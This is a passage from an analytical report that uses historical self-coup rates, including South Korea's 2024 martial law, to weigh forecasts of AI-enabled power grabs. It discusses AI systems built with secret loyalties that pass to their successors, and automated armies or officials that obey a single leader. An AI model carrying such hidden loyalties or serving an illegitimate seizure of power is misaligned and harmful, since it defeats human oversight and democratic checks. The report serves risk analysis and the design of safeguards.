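The success rate of about 80 percent describes leaders who chose when to attempt a self-coup, not a randomly chosen president. Leaders who expect to fail mostly don't try. Zhu models this decision for ordinary coups. If p is the chance of success, B the benefit of succeeding and C the loss from failing, a coup is worth attempting when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. If B and C are equal, p has to be above one half. Incumbents can presumably wait for better odds, because they stay in office if they do nothing.

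Zhu's figures for ordinary coups roughly fit this theory. Military dictatorships faced 110 attempts in 638 country-years, a rate of 17 percent, while democracies faced 122 in 5,303, or 2 percent. Yet plotters succeeded at similar rates, 48 percent of the time against military dictatorships and 52 percent against democracies. If plotters everywhere wait until their odds are about even, strong governments will face fewer attempts but won't defeat a larger share of them.

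To correct for this, Zhu estimated attempts and outcomes together. One equation predicts whether a coup attempt happens in a given country and year, another predicts whether it succeeds, and the model allows the unmeasured causes of each to be correlated. A positive correlation would mean that unmeasured conditions that encourage an attempt also help it succeed. Zhu's estimate was positive, at 0.71, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.445). It therefore doesn't show that the correction was needed, and the results support this kind of model less strongly than Zhu concludes.

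Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, model coup plotting as a coordination problem. Each potential participant has a private, imperfect impression of the regime's strength and joins if the regime seems weak enough. The coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least as large as the regime's strength. When impressions are very precise, the regime falls if its strength is below b/(1 + b), where b is the benefit of winning divided by the loss from failing. If the two are equal, this threshold is 0.5. If the benefit is three times the loss, the threshold rises to 0.75, so a regime of strength 0.6 would survive in the first case but fall in the second.

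To make their model estimable, Baker and colleagues assume that a coup attempt happens whenever its benefit is positive. The regime's hidden strength affects who joins and who wins, but not whether an attempt starts. This assumption rules out much of the caution that makes success rates hard to interpret. Both models deal with ordinary coups, and nobody seems to have fitted a similar model to self-coups.

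Multiplying the attempt rate by the success rate gives the rate of successful self-coups, which in Chin and Wright's data is about 0.7 percent a year, or 19 percent over 30 years. Abandoned plans and forgotten failures don't distort this figure, because neither produces a success. It is the safest of the estimates for readers who mainly want to know how often leaders carry out successful self-coups. The 80 percent success rate is useful for the narrower purpose of judging an attempt that has already begun.

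### Why attempts fail: South Korea in 2024

According to Chin and Wright, most self-coups that fail do so because military and party elites desert the leader. Large protests make soldiers nervous, and foreign condemnation can also help defeat the attempt. Leaders whose self-coups fail rarely stay in office for long. An ordinary coup removed President Dumarsais Estimé of Haiti in 1950, and Peru's Congress impeached Pedro Castillo in 2022. Only Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic stayed in office for more than a year, after agreeing in 1994 to early elections in which he would not stand.

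GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, reports that planning for South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's self-coup began as early as March 2024, and that Yoon had placed former pupils of his old high school in key posts in the army, police, intelligence service and prosecutor's office. He seems not to have secured the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual. On 3 December he declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission.

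The troops took the election commission's buildings but reached the Assembly late. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his rush to parliament and called on citizens to defend it. Crowds blocked soldiers from entering the main hall. Some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled, though GIGA stresses that significant parts of the force obeyed. All 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law, and Yoon backed down about six hours after declaring it.

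Eighteen of those 190 votes came from Yoon's own party. The other 172 were already a majority of the chamber, so the defectors did not decide that vote. Defectors mattered more for impeachment, which needed 200 votes when the other parties held only 192 seats. GIGA mostly credits the opposition and the public with stopping Yoon, and says a less amateurish attempt might have worked. The timing supports this, because if the troops had arrived before the legislators, there might have been no vote, and the soldiers who stalled would have had to decide what to do without knowing which side was winning.

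The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. His security service blocked a first attempt to arrest him, and investigators detained him on 15 January 2025. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April. Hwang (2026), in *Two years after martial law*, lists ten criminal cases against him. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and in July the Supreme Court finalized a separate seven-year sentence, mainly for obstructing his arrest. His only final acquittal, on a perjury charge, came in November (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026).

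Another case against Yoon bears on Cameron's argument that a frightening enemy helped Fujimori succeed in Peru. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), the case concerned drone flights into North Korea that were meant to provoke Pyongyang and create a pretext for martial law, and the Seoul High Court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. Yoon is also appealing against the life sentence and maintains that declaring martial law was a legitimate use of his powers. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty, and its verdict is due on 26 January 2027.

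## What the rates imply for AI-enabled power grabs

President Yoon needed soldiers to carry out his self-coup in South Korea, and some of them stalled or refused. Four months later, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers. They study AI-enabled power grabs, in which a person or small group relies on advanced AI to seize illegitimate power.

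They have in mind AI far more capable than that of early 2025. It would be better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and able to control robots that fully replace soldiers. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks moved opinion by only about one percentage point.

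### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and Forethought treats their reluctance to obey illegal orders as a crucial check on power. AI could weaken this check. A president could insist that military and government AI obey him personally. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later generations, including systems that an army eventually bought. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

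The plotters would not have to automate a whole army. Ordinary coups have succeeded with about 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how such small groups succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight each other and prefer to be on the winning side, so plotters win by making their success look inevitable. He thinks a tenth of an automated army would be enough if it secretly obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

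Less dramatic uses of AI would help a sitting leader too. Forethought mentions electoral commissions as a place where loyal AI would be especially worrying. In Guatemala, the five members of the electoral tribunal refused to organize Serrano's vote. If AI loyal to the president had been doing their job, he would not have needed their cooperation. In another of the scenarios, a head of state launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and blames a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Prosecutors in Seoul accuse Yoon of something similar with his drones over North Korea, so a leader could try this without AI, though AI might make it easier to carry out.

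### Stable democracies and the example of Venezuela

Forethought says that coups have been rare in stable democracies and are more typical of countries that mix democracy with autocracy. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* likewise puts over 90 percent of coups under non-democratic governments. Zhu's counts imply only 75 percent, so the share depends on who classifies the governments. These figures, like Forethought's total of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, describe ordinary coups and don't measure how often sitting leaders take extra power.

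On the AXRP podcast, Davidson says mature democracies are fairly robust to military coups but have recently looked much less robust to "executive coups", in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power. He confirms to the host that this is the same as a self-coup, or *autogolpe*. His best example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

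Venezuela's long slide would not count as a self-coup in most of the datasets, because it was mostly executive aggrandizement and not a sudden or clearly illegal act. It belongs in Baturo and Tolstrup's wider category of incumbent takeover. Davidson concedes that the concept of a coup is fuzzy, since people may only agree that one has happened near the end of the process. Forecasters who fear another Venezuela will start with too low a base rate if they take it from Chin and Wright's 46 events.

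### Davidson's 10 percent

In an interview with Gus Docker, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at "10% or something". He said he was thinking about the United States, and that he would say around 2 percent if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. The interview is Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), and the transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

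The estimate therefore covers only one country. It includes coups by company leaders as well as by presidents, since Davidson names both as the key threats. He doesn't say whether a failed attempt would count, but his reasoning concerns successful coups. When Docker also asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no number, though he thought a coup possible if AI came to automate AI research.

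At a constant annual risk, Davidson's estimate of 10 percent for the United States with AI works out to 0.35 percent a year, and his 2 percent without AI to 0.07 percent. Democracies in general have had successful self-coups at a rate of about 0.7 percent a year without AI, so his estimate with AI is only about half the historical average. That average includes many young presidential democracies, which helps explain the gap. His figure without AI is also below the upper bound of 0.24 percent a year for the invented class of rich, old democracies.

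Davidson doesn't expect a constant rate, however. He thinks the danger will rise and then fall, because a society that had deployed AI systems committed to preserving the balance of power would be much safer than today's democracies. If the whole 10 percent risk were concentrated in a single five-year period, which is this report's assumption and not his forecast, the risk during those years would be 2.1 percent a year, three times the historical average for democracies.

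On AXRP, Davidson again gives 10 percent for the United States, this time with no time limit, and calls the number "very made up". He reasons that someone powerful has to decide to do something egregious and that the plan has to work, and he gives each step a chance of about 40 percent. Multiplying the two gives 16 percent. He says the answer should perhaps be higher because a company and a president are separate routes. Two independent routes at 16 percent each would give 29 percent. He also lists conditions he considers only fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI, and these would lower the figure. Both interview estimates come from one person's intuition, so their agreement adds little evidence.

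Hardly anyone else seems to have published a forecast in 2025 or 2026 that starts from the rate of coups or self-coups. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) mention a "self-coup" by people already in office as one way of misusing an automated military, but they do not use past cases to estimate how likely one is. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *AI-enabled coups* weigh takeover by humans against takeover by AI systems and ask whether one would make the other less likely. Their discussion matters for setting priorities but doesn't test Davidson's number against history.

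### How AI could change the rate

The 0.7 percent annual risk for democracies in general is an attempt rate of 0.87 percent multiplied by a success rate of about 80 percent. If AI made every attempt succeed and changed nothing else, the risk would rise by about a quarter, to 0.87 percent. AI could multiply the risk several times over only if it led to more attempts, or in countries where attempts have tended to fail.

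Established democracies may be such countries, since the American and South Korean attempts both failed. Suppose that an established democracy has a 0.34 percent chance of an attempt each year and that 20 percent of attempts succeed. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to reproduce Davidson's 2 percent over 30 years. The table shows the 30-year risk if we also assume that AI makes success certain, doubles the number of attempts, or does both.

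| Assumed effect of AI | Average democracy (0.87% attempt rate, 80% success) | Established democracy (assumed 0.34% attempt rate, 20% success) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 2% |
| Every attempt succeeds | 23% | 10% |
| Attempts double | 34% | 4% |
| Both | 41% | 19% |

In the established democracy, raising the success rate to 100 percent is enough to produce Davidson's fivefold increase without any more attempts. In the average democracy, it makes little difference. His estimate is therefore compatible with the historical record but gets little support from it. Both attempts in established democracies failed, but that is consistent with a true success rate as high as 78 percent. If the rate were that high, AI could add very little by improving it.

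The table also wrongly treats attempts and successes as independent. Zhu's model of ordinary coups can be applied to ten hypothetical presidents whose chances of success in a self-coup are 5 percent, 15 percent and so on up to 95 percent. If the benefit of success equals the loss from failure, the five with chances above 50 percent will try, and on average 3.75 will succeed, a success rate of 75 percent. If AI adds 20 percentage points to everyone's chance, up to a maximum of 100 percent, seven will try and on average 5.75 will succeed. The number of successful self-coups rises by 53 percent, but the success rate rises only from 75 to 82 percent, so a forecaster who watched the success rate alone would miss most of the change.

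AI could also increase the benefit of winning. Forethought suggests that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. If the ten presidents kept their original chances of success but the benefit of winning became three times the loss from failing, every president with a chance above 25 percent would try. Seven would try, and on average 4.55 would succeed. The success rate would fall to 65 percent, but the number of successful self-coups would rise.

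These adjustments all assume that AI helps the attacker. It could also help legislators, courts and journalists notice an attempt early, and military AI that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to recruit than many human soldiers. The multiplier would then be below one. Forethought thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they saw an easy chance, so safeguards that a determined leader could eventually remove might still prevent a large share of attempts.

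### Whether past self-coups are a fair comparison

The datasets cover people who already govern, but half of Davidson's worry is about people who run companies. There is little precedent for a company seizing a state. On AXRP, Davidson mentions the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic", but he knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to take over. The host suggests Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who marched towards Moscow and gave up, as an example. The lack of precedent is not very reassuring, because arms makers have needed soldiers to operate their weapons and have had rivals supplying the same army, and Davidson expects AI to weaken both constraints. The rule of three can't supply an upper bound here, because it only works for years in which the event could have happened, and there have been none, since no company has yet had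 an automated army to misuse.

The rates are also hard to apply because most of the recorded self-coups took place in countries that do not develop frontier AI, while the leading systems come from the United States and China. The United States is a presidential democracy, and Qi's counts for that type of government, combined with the thesis's overall success rate, would imply a 31 percent chance of a successful autocoup in 30 years. Davidson's figure without AI is 2 percent. The choice of reference class changes the estimate about fifteenfold, more than any of the assumed effects of AI in the table. Davidson thinks both China and Russia run a very large risk of an executive coup, but he adds that in China it might only cement a system that already exists, so it is hard to say what a new self-coup there would consist of.

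Past takeovers were also reversible. Fujimori's lasted eight years. Dictators have had to keep their supporters content, and supporters can change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. A historical rate counts Fujimori's takeover and a permanent one as one success each, so it doesn't measure how much worse the permanent one would be.

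Forecasters still have good reason to start from the base rate. It is the only measured evidence of how often people at the top of a government try to take more power than the law allows, and the executive version of Davidson's scenario begins with such a person. Starting there also makes forecasters state how much they expect AI to change the rate, and through which factor, instead of guessing a single number. And some of the danger would arrive while existing institutions still worked in the old way. Davidson said on The Cognitive Revolution that fairly limited AI could make backsliding significantly worse and a military coup easier, though complete control by one person would need much more powerful systems.

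One reply is that the attempt rate reflects leaders' ambition only after they have considered who might refuse to help them. Davidson describes American soldiers as strongly loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues are too. That confidence may have deterred some leaders from making attempts, which no dataset would record. If AI removed it, attempts could increase by a factor that can't be estimated from the historical record. The period used to calculate the rate may also be unrepresentative. An interview with Davidson by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, opens with the remark that democracy has been the exception for most of history. This reply seems right, and it means that the base rate can't serve as an upper limit on the risk.

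The argument that AI invalidates the comparison depends on the same point. If machines replaced soldiers and obeyed only the leader, there would be no soldiers to desert, and past failures would not help forecasters predict future ones.

But a president would first have to obtain such an army. Generals would have to buy it and legislators pay for it, and people in the military or the legislature could object to a design that answered to one person. Forethought recommends spreading control of military AI among several officials and buying it from several suppliers. Davidson adds on AXRP that one company's system could operate a robot while another's had the power to shut it down. A president trying to defeat these arrangements would be fighting the other branches of government, as presidents have before, and past self-coups are reasonable evidence about how often presidents start such fights.

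Those safeguards could still fail in an emergency. Davidson imagines a president who argues during a confrontation with China that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and who wins the argument because the country is in a hurry. Fear of the Shining Path helped Fujimori similarly. Once the military AI obeyed the president, the historical success rate would be a poor guide, because it comes from leaders whose soldiers could still change sides.
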